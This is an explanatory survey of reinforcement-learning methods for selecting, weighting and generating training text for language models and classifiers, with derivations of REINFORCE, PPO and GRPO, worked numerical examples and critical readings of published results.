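# Reinforcement learning for selecting and generating training text

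## How reinforcement learning can search for useful training text

Some training examples improve a machine-learning model more than others. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, is one way to search for the more useful ones. A second model picks, edits or writes training text, some procedure scores that text by how much it helps the first model, and the second model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Researchers first tried this on small text classifiers and now apply it to large language models that write training data for other models or for themselves.

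The learner (also called the student, solver or target model) is the model that trains on the examples. A selector is a model that decides which existing examples the learner trains on, and a generator is a model that writes or edits examples.

For example, a learner might be trained for sentiment classification, which here means reading a film review and outputting "positive" or "negative". Its owner has 500 labelled reviews, and the learner often makes mistakes on negation. Data selection means choosing which reviews to train on from a larger pool, such as 50,000 web reviews with star ratings as rough labels and many duplicates. Data augmentation means making altered copies of the existing reviews, for instance by swapping "delightful" for "charming" or by translating a review into German and back. The owner could also ask a language model to write new labelled reviews, which are called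 synthetic text.

Altering text is riskier than altering pictures. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but changing a single word can change the meaning of a whole sentence, as *SDA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out. Random deletion, one of the standard word-level operations the paper lists, can turn "the plot is never dull" into "the plot is dull" while leaving the positive label in place.

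Rules of thumb, such as removing duplicates and very short reviews, help with selection, but they ignore what the model has already learned. A model that has trained on hundreds of variants of "I loved this film" gains almost nothing from another, while a single review with a double negative might correct a whole class of its errors.

### Two loops

Methods of this kind run one training process inside another. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call them the inner update loop and the outer reinforcement-learning loop. Their system, SEAL, is a language model that writes its own training data. For the film reviews, one round would go like this:

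1. The generator writes a batch of labelled reviews, or a selector picks a batch from the pool.
2. The learner trains on the batch. Some methods skip the training and only query the learner, for example to see how often it classifies the new reviews correctly.
3. Some measurement of the learner, such as its accuracy on 200 reviews that the owner held back, becomes the reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator or selector so that batches with high reward become more likely.

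Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, write the goal compactly. If $D$ is the dataset, $\mathcal{A}(D)$ the learner after training on it, and $\Phi$ the measure of interest, the generator $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi}\left[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\right],$$

the average value of the measure over the datasets that the generator produces. Taken literally this is very expensive. Each full training run of the learner yields a single number, and Thrush and colleagues estimate that the computation could come to thousands of times that of a typical reinforcement-learning problem for language models. The number is also uninformative. If a batch of 100 reviews raises accuracy by half a point, nobody can tell from that figure which reviews deserve the credit. Much of the research in this area is a search for rewards that are cheaper, or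 that attach to single texts, or both.

The learner and the generator can be the same model, as in SEAL, or two separate models. The learner can start afresh in every round, as in the algorithm of Thrush and colleagues, or continue from the previous round. If it continues, the value of a text changes as the learner improves. For example, a review that taught it negation in round 3 is no longer useful in round 30. Rewards computed with an older version of the model therefore become outdated, so Zweiger and colleagues score every new piece of training data with the current version.

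### Why ordinary backpropagation falls short

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the final error, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. It would be convenient to improve training text the same way, by working backwards from the gain in accuracy through the learner's training to find better words.

Two obstacles make it hard to optimise training text using derivatives. First, text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and a token such as "dull" can't be changed by a tiny amount. A pixel can get slightly brighter, and Thrush and colleagues cite earlier work that optimised training images by small perturbations. Second, the benefit of a text appears only after the learner has trained on it, so the derivatives have to be traced back through every step of that training.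 If the benefit is measured by accuracy, the derivative of the measure itself is also uninformative, because a tiny change in the learner usually leaves the number of right answers unchanged.

When the measure is smooth, Thrush and colleagues compute a metagradient, which is the measure's derivative with respect to the weight of each training example. From this they can tell whether the learner would have done better with slightly more or less weight on an example, but not which words to write instead. They still need reinforcement learning to choose the words, with the metagradient as the reward.

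Reinforcement learning requires much less than backpropagation. The generator must be able to sample texts and compute each one's probability, and any procedure can supply the reward as long as it returns a number for each text. In *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation*, Tang, Guerin and Lin (2022) consider reinforcement learning well suited to rewards without derivatives because it learns discrete policies (rules for choosing actions). They also name data augmentation as one of two directions in which interest was rising.

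### REINFORCE and the baseline

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions. For a selector, an action is the choice of an example. For a generator, an action can be defined in two ways. Yu and colleagues describe the usual one for text, where each next token is an action and the tokens so far are the state. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating the whole text as one action, since the reward arrives only at the end. The basic update is the same either way, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

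Write $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes text $x$, and $R(x)$ for the reward of that text. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\, R(x).$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ by the chain rule, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_x R(x)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x) \right].$$

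The right-hand side is an average over texts that the generator writes, so it can be estimated by sampling, and it does not contain the derivative of $R$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, samples a text, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the text more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. Williams (1992) introduced the algorithm in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved that, with a constant step size, its average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward.

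The derivation assumed that $R$ does not depend on $\theta$. This is false when one model is both generator and learner, but Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as fixed and accept the approximation. They also show that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the update amounts to filtered fine-tuning, which means sampling many outputs and doing ordinary supervised training on those with reward 1.

REINFORCE is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a reference level $b$, the baseline, from every reward. This leaves the expected update alone:

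$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x) \right] = b \sum_x \nabla \pi_\theta(x) = b\, \nabla \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the contributions of the baseline $b$ cancel on average. Williams's one condition is that $b$ must not depend on the text just drawn. The difference $R(x) - b$ is called the advantage, and it is positive for texts whose reward is above the baseline.

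For example, suppose the generator can write only three reviews, all labeled "positive", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each review earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how much it helps the learner, and in this invented example the rewards are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. A softmax function computes the probabilities from a raw score for each review, called its logit. Albrecht and Herrmann (2024) work through the derivatives of the softmax in *Multi-Armed Bandits*. The expected update to the logit of review $a$ is $\pi(a)\,(R(a) - \bar{R})$, where $\pi(a)$ is the review's probability, $R(a)$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward under the policy, here $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.42$.

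| Review | Probability | Reward | Expected logit update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I loved this film." | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.110 |
| B: "I expected to hate it and I didn't." | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.114 |
| C: "Not bad at all." | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.004 |

One step of size 1 along these updates moves the probabilities to about 0.456, 0.342 and 0.203 and lifts the mean reward from 0.42 to 0.446. (C becomes very slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because A lost more.)

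The algorithm updates on single draws, however, not on these expected values, and half the time it draws A. Without a baseline, A's reward of 0.2 is positive, so the update raises A's logit by $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.10$ and the worst review becomes more likely. B's larger updates outweigh this only over many draws. With a baseline of 0.42, the same draw lowers A's logit by 0.11. The baseline also reduces the standard deviation of the update to B's logit from about 0.29 to 0.10, while the average stays at 0.114.

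The gap widens if all rewards are far from zero. Adding 4 to each reward in the table leaves the expected update unchanged, but without a baseline, every draw of A then raises its logit by 2.1. Lecture notes from McGill University (2023) describe a standard test of this kind, with ten actions and a mean reward of +4 instead of zero. The shift did not affect the algorithm with a baseline, because the baseline adapts immediately to the new level.

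### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Most work on language models uses one of two descendants of REINFORCE. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with the fact that sampling text is slow, so that engineers want several updates out of each batch, commonly one to four according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the first update the generator is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ of a text's new probability to its old one, and limits how far the batch can push the policy. With advantage $A$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$, it maximises

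$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right).$$

Review B starts at probability 0.30, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this batch stops increasing its probability once it passes 0.36. In practice, PPO does this calculation for each token. PPO also trains a value model, usually another network of the same kind, which predicts the coming reward from the text so far. This prediction serves as the baseline.

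Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples a group of outputs from the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four draws from one prompt give A, A, B and C. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.245, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, +1.63 and 0. If all four rewards were equal, the group would provide no signal. As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups whose rewards barely differ. When the reward comes from a training run, those small differences may be mostly noise.

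*BASIS* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO both subtract a baseline to reduce variance, and that a good baseline takes computation in either case, because PPO trains a value model and GRPO samples repeatedly from each prompt. Repeated sampling can require more computation for a generator of training text than for other models, because every extra text needs its own reward, and calculating that reward may require another update of the learner.

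The remaining piece is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. A reward only stands in for what people want, and a policy under heavy pressure to raise it can end up writing junk. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and floods of special characters among the symptoms. The penalty changes the quantity that training maximises to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

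where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ over the generator's own texts, and it grows when the generator often writes things that the starting model would rarely have written.

In the example of the three reviews, the best policy without a penalty writes review B every time. Each copy earns 0.8, but a dataset containing only copies of B is useless for training. This is the simplest form of loss of variety, the narrowing of a generator's output to a few kinds of text. With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$. The three reviews then have probabilities of 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19 for $\beta = 1$, and 0.07, 0.85 and 0.08 for a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.2$.

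Most training on human preferences still used the penalty in 2026, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have dropped it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Part of the reason is that a reward that checks a final answer is hard to inflate without solving the problem. Rewards for training text are seldom that hard to inflate, so the trend is weak evidence against using the penalty when training a model to select or generate such text.

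### What the reward can measure

The mathematics leaves the choice of reward $R$ open. Researchers have based rewards on whether an example is realistic and correctly labelled, whether the learner improved after training on it, whether an estimate predicts that it will help, and whether it is of the right difficulty.

Realism is the oldest of these rewards in text generation. Yu and colleagues train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes generated sentences from real ones, and reward the generator when the discriminator classifies its output as real. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also uses a discriminator for its reward, and suggests that future rewards could encode usefulness or privacy directly. Realism alone is a poor guide to teaching value. Any discriminator would classify "I loved this film" as real, yet it earned 0.2 in the table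 above. A realistic review can also have the wrong label, so labels need a separate check.

Rewarding measured improvement comes closest to what the learner's owner wants. In the basic version of SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues give a reward of 1 if training on the text improves the model's performance on the task, and 0 otherwise. Computing each reward of this kind requires updating the model once and evaluating it once.

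Predicted help is the cheaper substitute. It rests on influence, an estimate of how much training on one example changes a chosen measure of the learner. *Optimsyn* (2026) combines influence with a validity check. It trains a model to write rubrics from which another model produces question–answer pairs, and the reward for a pair is

$$\text{Valid} \times \text{Influence} - \lambda\,(1 - \text{Valid}),$$

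where Valid is 1 if the pair passes automatic checks of format, non-triviality and safety, and 0 if it fails. A pair that fails costs $\lambda$ however large its estimated influence.

Difficulty can be measured by querying the learner, without a training run. The usual measure is the solve rate, the share of attempts in which the learner answers a question correctly. Questions with very high or very low solve rates tend to teach little. If the learner trains with GRPO, this is because every advantage is zero when all its answers in a group are right or all are wrong. *Autodata* (2026) gives some evidence that harder problems are more useful for training. It compared training on an existing set of generated problems with training on an equally large set of more challenging problems, which an iterative process had built from the first. On the combined validation set, scores averaged over eight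 attempts rose by 2.42% with the original problems and by 3.20% with the harder ones. Training on both sets together, with twice as much data, raised scores by 2.70%. The harder problems helped even on validation questions of the original kind. However, the iterative process may have changed more than difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from difficulty alone.

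## Choosing among existing examples

A selector goes through the pool of 50,000 web reviews one at a time and keeps or drops each. This makes selection a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which the current state holds everything relevant to the next choice. The state is the selector's input, which usually includes a numerical representation of the current review and often a summary of the reviews already kept. The summary helps the selector avoid keeping many copies of the same review. The action is to keep or drop the review, and the reward comes from the learner after it has trained on the kept reviews.

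Supervised learning would need a set of reviews labeled as useful or useless for training, which nobody has. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the whole collection, but if that score arrives after the last review, all 50,000 decisions receive the same reward. Much of the design work goes into providing rewards earlier and spreading each one over fewer decisions.

### Filtering noisy relation labels

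In *Reinforcement Learning for Relation Classification from Noisy Data*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a relation classifier, which names the relation between two entities in a sentence. Their labels came from distant supervision, which copies labels from a database of facts. If the database lists Barack Obama as born in the United States, every sentence that mentions both gets the label BornIn, even one that only calls Obama the 44th president of the United States. The selector was meant to drop such sentences.

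Splitting the data into bags lets the selector receive a reward after each bag instead of at the end of the dataset. Each bag holds all the sentences that mention one pair of entities, and these sentences share one label. The training data has 522,611 sentences and 281,270 entity pairs, so the average bag has fewer than two sentences and each reward covers very few decisions.

For each sentence the state $s$ combines three things: the classifier's internal representation of the sentence, the average representation of the sentences already kept from the bag, and vectors for the two entities. The policy is a logistic function of these features,

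$$\pi(\text{keep} \mid s) = \sigma(W F(s) + b),$$

where $F(s)$ is the feature vector, $W$ and $b$ are the parameters to learn, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The selector samples its decisions from these probabilities. Once it has gone through the bag, the reward is the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the bag's label $r$ over the set $\hat{B}$ of kept sentences:

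$$R = \frac{1}{|\hat{B}|} \sum_{x \in \hat{B}} \log p(r \mid x).$$

Suppose a bag has three sentences, and the classifier gives the label BornIn probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Keeping all three gives a reward of −1.07, keeping the first two gives −0.46, and keeping only the first gives −0.22. Because the reward is an average, the best non-empty selection is always just the sentence with the highest label probability, which encourages the selector to keep few sentences.

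If the selector drops every sentence in a bag, there are no scores to average, so Feng and colleagues set the reward to the average over all sentences in the training data. The selector then earns more by dropping the whole bag when even the best sentence scores below that average, for example when the best sentence scores −1.2 and the average is −0.6. The rule matters because 53 of the 100 bags that Feng and colleagues checked had no sentence expressing the labelled relation. Earlier methods kept at least one sentence from every bag.

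The selector is trained using REINFORCE without a baseline, and every decision in a bag receives the bag's reward. This reward is a log-probability, which is never positive, so each update makes the sampled decisions less likely. The selector learns only because bad decisions lose more probability than good ones.

The reward is also partly circular, because it measures how well the sentences fit the predictions of a classifier that learned from the noisy labels. Feng and colleagues therefore train the classifier on all the data first, then the selector with the classifier frozen, and finally both together, using slow-moving copies of the two networks for stability. They call the pre-training "quite crucial".

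On 300 hand-labelled sentences, the classifier with the selector reached an accuracy of 0.64, against 0.60 for the same classifier trained on all the data. Macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every relation equal weight, rose from 0.40 to 0.42. These gains are modest, since the difference in accuracy amounts to 12 sentences.

Checking the selector's own decisions is more informative. Of 300 training sentences, it kept 64, of which 45 had correct labels, and dropped 236, of which 177 had wrong labels. It was therefore right 74% of the time, compared with 65% if it had dropped everything. The share of correct labels doubled, from 35% in the sample to 70% among the kept sentences, but the selector discarded 59 of the 104 correctly labeled sentences. It did better on whole bags, since of 100 bags that it dropped entirely, 86 contained only noise. It also beat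 a greedy rule that kept the same number of sentences by taking those the pre-trained classifier found most probable, which suggests that the policy had learned more than a ranking by confidence.

### Learned active learning and hand-written rules

Selection can also happen before labels exist. In active learning, a person labels only the examples that an algorithm picks, and the usual rule is to pick those the current model is least certain about. Fang, Li and Cohn (2017), in *Learning how to Active Learn*, replaced this rule with a learned policy. They applied it to named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Sentences arrive in a stream, and the selector either requests a label for each one or skips it, with a limit of 200 labelled sentences. Its input includes the sentence's words, the current model's predictions for each word,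 and the model's overall confidence.

The reward arrives after every decision. It is the change in the model's score $m$ on held-out text, and these changes add up to the total improvement:

$$(m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) + \dots + (m_n - m_{n-1}) = m_n - m_0.$$

So the selector gets frequent feedback while still being trained to maximize the final score. The terms cancel only approximately because Fang and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step. Instead of a policy gradient, they used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The selector then takes the action with the highest estimate.

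Training a policy like this takes a lot of labelled text. Fang and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated rounds on languages that had plenty, hiding the labels and revealing them only for the sentences the policy selected. They then transferred the policy to a new language using word vectors shared across several languages. The table gives F1 scores after 200 labelled sentences.

| Method | German | Dutch | Spanish |
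|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.6 | 45.2 | 40.7 |
| Least certain first | 54.2 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| Policy learned on English | 57.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| Policy learned on three other languages | 62.7 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Policy plus pre-trained tagger | 70.7 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

The last row is not comparable with the others because its tagger had already been trained on English and scored around 40 before it was trained on any labels in the new language. The policies in the two rows above it did better than the uncertainty rule, but they kept adjusting to rewards from held-out labelled text in the new language. A language that needs active learning may have little of this text available. The version with the pre-trained tagger doesn't use it and requests all 200 labels in one batch.

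REINFORCE can also take a long time to learn a good policy, because an untrained selector explores by keeping and dropping sentences more or less at random. *Posterior-regularized REINFORCE for Instance Selection in Distant Supervision* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the bags and terminal reward of Feng and colleagues and adds 134 hand-written rules that recognise reliable sentences. When a sentence matches a rule, the probability of dropping it is multiplied by $1/e$, and the keep and drop probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A keep probability of 0.5 becomes 0.73, and one of 0.1 becomes 0.23. The rules guide exploration but match only about 4% of the training sentences, so the selector still has to explore.

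Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the raw data, on data filtered by plain REINFORCE, and on data filtered with the rules. Filtering with the rules gave the best precision–recall curve. The researchers also claim much more efficient training but report no timings, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

### Putting a value on each example

Feng and colleagues' bag-level reward measures whether the classifier agrees with a label. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) instead rewards performance on a small, clean validation set. Its selector gives each example a probability of being kept, independently of the other examples. In each round, the selector takes a batch of 2,000 examples and decides which to keep by sampling from these probabilities. The learner then takes 200 training steps on the kept examples. The reward depends on whether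 the learner's validation loss is below its recent moving average, which serves as the baseline. If the loss is below the average, all 2,000 decisions become more likely.

One number for 2,000 decisions gives little information about any single decision. The method still works because the selector is a network that takes each example's features and label as input, so if mislabelled examples look alike, it can learn about them as a group over many rounds. After training, the keep probabilities can be used to rank the data.

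Most of the experiments used images and tables. The only reported test of adaptation on text trained a spam filter on emails and applied it to SMS messages. Treating all the emails equally gave 68.4% accuracy, and using the learned values gave 90.3%. Data Shapley, which estimates an example's average contribution across many training subsets, reached 86.4%. The large gain is plausible because emails and text messages differ so much. When training and test data came from the same source and had clean labels, removing the lowest-valued examples helped only marginally. Yoon and colleagues found that 100 to 400 validation examples were enough to detect corrupted labels reasonably well.

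### Clusters as actions for fine-tuning

These early learners were small enough to update after every bag or batch, but a language model with a billion parameters is too large for that. Its fine-tuning data (the examples for further training on a particular task) may also run to a million items. In *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025) make the problem smaller by grouping the data by meaning, typically into 64 clusters, so that one action adds a whole cluster. They also compute the reward with a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the learner.

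The state is the set of clusters chosen so far. To score a new cluster, Jha and colleagues train the proxy, which has 600 million parameters, on 64 examples from each chosen cluster and measure its loss on a validation sample. The reward is the improvement in a transformed loss,

$$R = f(L_{\text{with}}) - f(L_{\text{without}}), \qquad f(L) = 5 - 2\ln(2L),$$

where $L_{\text{with}}$ and $L_{\text{without}}$ are the losses with and without the new cluster. The logarithm magnifies small differences when losses are already low. Once the selection reaches about 5% of the data, the real learner, with 1.5 billion parameters, trains on it.

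They tried DQN and PPO, each with variants. One PPO variant has a warm start, in which its value model first learns the rewards of single clusters. They also tried CLIMB-Disc, a search method that trains no policy. It fits a small network to predict the reward of a set of clusters, tests the most promising sets with the proxy, and refits the network. The table shows test accuracy on four tasks: ANLI (whether one sentence follows from another), GooglePlay (sentiment of app reviews), MetaHate (hate speech) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects).

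| Training data | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.8 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 49.4 |
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| 5% with highest proxy loss | 57.4 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| Best of random cluster sets | 55.6 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| DQN | 57.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
| PPO | 54.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| PPO, warm start | 56.2 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
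| CLIMB-Disc | 53.8 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 41.7 |

The abstract claims that a 5% subset matches or beats the full data across the four datasets, by up to 10.8 points, but the table supports this for only two. CLIMB-Disc produced both wins, 10.8 points on MetaHate and 0.3 on GooglePlay. The best subset falls 7 points short of the full data on ANLI and almost 4 points short on MMLU, where it was chosen by PPO with an exploration bonus and scored 45.7. The best result from an actual learned policy is 88.0 on MetaHate, 4.8 points above the full data.

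Even that number is uncertain. In an ablation, PPO with a warm start scored 88.0 on MetaHate with a 125-million-parameter proxy, but only 73.1 with a 600-million-parameter proxy, about the same as random choice. All the other DQN and PPO variants did worse than random choice on MetaHate, while taking the examples with the highest loss scored 84.0. Because the results vary so much between variants, and there were no repeated runs to measure the noise, they can't establish that reinforcement learning found a good selection rule. The evidence is better on GooglePlay and MMLU, where DQN beat a random subset by 7.3 and 3.4 points.

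The search problem is also much smaller than the $2^{64}$ possible subsets of 64 clusters that Jha and colleagues stress, because a 5% budget allows only three or four clusters. There are 41,664 ways to choose three and 635,376 ways to choose four. A sequential policy has little advantage in a problem with so few steps, which may be why a direct search did so well.

Selecting a subset and training on it took less than half as long as training on all the data, not counting the hyperparameter search. When the subset was limited to 1/32 of the data, though, DQN was slower than random selection and no more accurate.

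### Setting the mixture for pretraining

Pretraining corpora are larger still, so most methods choose the proportions of different kinds of text instead of individual examples. They divide the corpus into domains, such as encyclopaedia articles, code and web pages, and the action is a list of weights that determines how much of the data for the next stretch of training comes from each domain.

In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this to continual pretraining, where a general model trains further on one subject (here mathematics) and tends to get worse at others. They divide the text into 52 domains, 26 topics each for general and mathematical text. Before any reinforcement learning, they sample 384 schedules for changing the domains' weights, train a small proxy model on each, and test it after every step on general knowledge and mathematics. The agent, a network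 with only 2.1 million parameters, then learns from these records without new experiments.

An agent that learns only from records can greatly overestimate the value of actions that never occurred in the data, and its policy will then choose those actions. The algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning, counters this with a penalty that lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions. During the real training run, the agent takes the past weights and test results as input and outputs the next weights.

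With general and mathematical text as the two data categories, a 3-billion-parameter learner trained with the agent averaged 47.0 over 12 benchmarks. The average was 38.5 after training on mathematics alone, and 44.0 with RegMix, which fits a regression to small runs and picks one fixed mixture. A version of the agent that had only the preliminary supervised training scored 45.0, so reinforcement learning added 2 points in this setting. Across three learners and two ways of dividing the data, it added between 0.25 and 2.1 points, about 1 on average. The sample schedules took 1,996 GPU hours, roughly as much as one full run of the learner, but they have to be run only once. The agent also worked for code without retraining, with an average of 46.3 against 44.9 for RegMix.

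*AC-ODM* (Ma, Dang and Liao, 2025) learns to set domain weights while the model trains. It builds on ODM, an earlier method that treats each domain as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. ODM updates the weights from the losses on recent batches (*DataFlex*, 2026). AC-ODM replaces the bandit with an actor and a critic. The actor is a network that maps the state of training to domain weights, and the critic predicts future reward and gives the actor the direction in which to change the weights. The state includes the loss on each domain, its recent change, and the size of the model's parameters.

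The reward for domain $i$ is the alignment between its gradient and the gradients of all the other domains:

$$W_i = \Big\langle \nabla \ell_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla \ell_j \Big\rangle,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on domain $i$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on domain $i$ lowers the summed loss of the other domains by about $\eta W_i$, so the reward favours text that also helps elsewhere. No separate evaluation is necessary, and the extra computation adds 0.4% to each step.

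The experiments trained a model of 1 billion parameters on The Pile, a public corpus with 22 domains. ODM needed 41,667 steps to reach its best perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. AC-ODM needed 28,356, or 12,010 if the actor had first learned on a proxy with 410 million parameters. When the proxy's training is included, the proxy version was 1.47 times as fast as ODM, compared with 1.46 times without a proxy. With a smaller proxy of 160 million parameters, it was 2.08 times as fast.

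The benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Accuracy on MMLU without worked examples was 30.0%, against 23.5% for ODM and 25% for guessing among the four answers. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Ma and colleagues report 72.6%, against 32.5% for ODM and 14.1% for the corpus's standard weights. This is hard to believe for a model of this size trained on 50 billion tokens, especially as the policy reduced the share of code from GitHub. Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.6% after training on 100 billion tokens of general text, and 27.3% after further training on code alone. An evaluation error seems more likely to me than a mixture this good.

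All of these methods depend on how the training data is divided into domains. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a better optimiser can't recover distinctions lost in that division. When Ma and colleagues merged the 22 domains of The Pile into 11 and then 5, perplexity at the same point in training worsened from 13.4 to 13.9 and then 14.1. Relying on small proxy runs brings a separate risk, since *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that the domains that look important in them may not be the ones that matter at full scale.

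*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) returns to selecting individual texts rather than whole domains. Its algorithm samples several candidate subsets, scores each with predefined metrics, and uses a policy gradient to make the choices in the higher-scoring subsets more likely. Training no learner inside the loop keeps the compute manageable, but the result can only be as good as the metrics.

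### What The Pile can't measure

A selector's score means little if a trivial choice does just as well. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found this problem in The Pile. They used the 17 domains without copyright restrictions, where the web text in PileCC makes up 41% of the tokens. A 124-million-parameter model trained on PileCC alone beat one trained on data chosen by ADO, a leading selection method that forecasts each domain's loss. The selectors scored almost the same, and the small differences followed from how each one sampled PileCC.

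On this benchmark, the ideal selector would therefore learn to pick one domain and ignore the other 16. That undermines the downstream accuracies Ma and colleagues report for The Pile, since they did not include a model trained on PileCC alone. Their perplexity results are less open to this objection, because they are averaged over all 22 domains, which include patents and mathematics as well as web pages, and because AC-ODM also converged faster than ODM on a different corpus, SlimPajama. The Data Mixing Agent is not affected because it used other data.

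Su and colleagues moved their own tests to the Common Pile, which has 30 sources, the largest with about 14% of the data. Their selector, EpiSelect, maximises epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner can extract from data. They estimate it as the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss. Text scores high if it keeps lowering the loss for a long time. Repetitive text scores low because the loss drops at once, and random noise does because the loss never drops.

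EpiSelect uses no reinforcement learning. (The same paper's generator, EpiGen, does.) During training it repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each domain $m$,

$$\hat{L}_m = \epsilon_m + \beta_m \Big( \sum_k \gamma_{m,k}\, n_k \Big)^{-\alpha_m},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tokens seen from domain $k$, $\gamma_{m,k}$ is how much they help on domain $m$, and the other parameters set the curve's floor, height and steepness. From the fitted curves it calculates how much epiplexity each domain would add next, and it samples more from those that would add most.

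The 124-million-parameter model scored an average of 39.5% with EpiSelect, 39.4% with ADO and 38.7% with no selection across ten tasks and three runs. With 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 43.3%, 42.8% and 42.2%. On this corpus, where no single domain can determine the outcome, selection raised the average score by about one percentage point. The gain came from curve fitting, and Su and colleagues did not test a reinforcement-learning selector on this corpus.

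## Editing and generating labelled text for classifiers

A selector can only pick from existing text. If none of the 50,000 web reviews contains a double negative, the learner will not learn to handle one under any selection rule, so the missing examples have to come from editing old reviews or writing new ones.

A new example needs a correct label and readable wording, but it also has to differ enough from the existing examples to add something, and these demands conflict. An exact copy of the positive review "the plot is never dull" adds nothing, while "the story never drags" keeps the label and brings new words. Deleting "never" from the original gives "the plot is dull", which is new but no longer matches the positive label. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) explains that variety comes from changing part of the original, and any change may alter the true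 label. The paper manages this trade-off with the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's paraphrasing is. At temperature 0 the paraphrases were valid but identical, and values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) calls the two properties affinity and diversity, and reports that models gain most from data that has both. One way to measure affinity is to train a model on the original data and compare its accuracy on altered and unaltered held-out examples:

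$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered examples}}{\text{accuracy on original examples}}.$$

If a classifier labels 90% of the original reviews correctly and 72% of the altered ones, affinity is 0.8. But affinity doesn't show why accuracy fell. The edits may have made the labels wrong, or they may have produced correctly labelled reviews that are hard for the classifier, which are the ones it should train on.

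The edits most likely to preserve a text's label are also not always the most useful. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) cites a comparison in which randomly swapping and deleting words helped a classifier more than replacing words with synonyms, which is much more likely to preserve the label. *STA* (2023) found that text written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was very diverse but matched its intended labels less well until a self-checking step filtered it.

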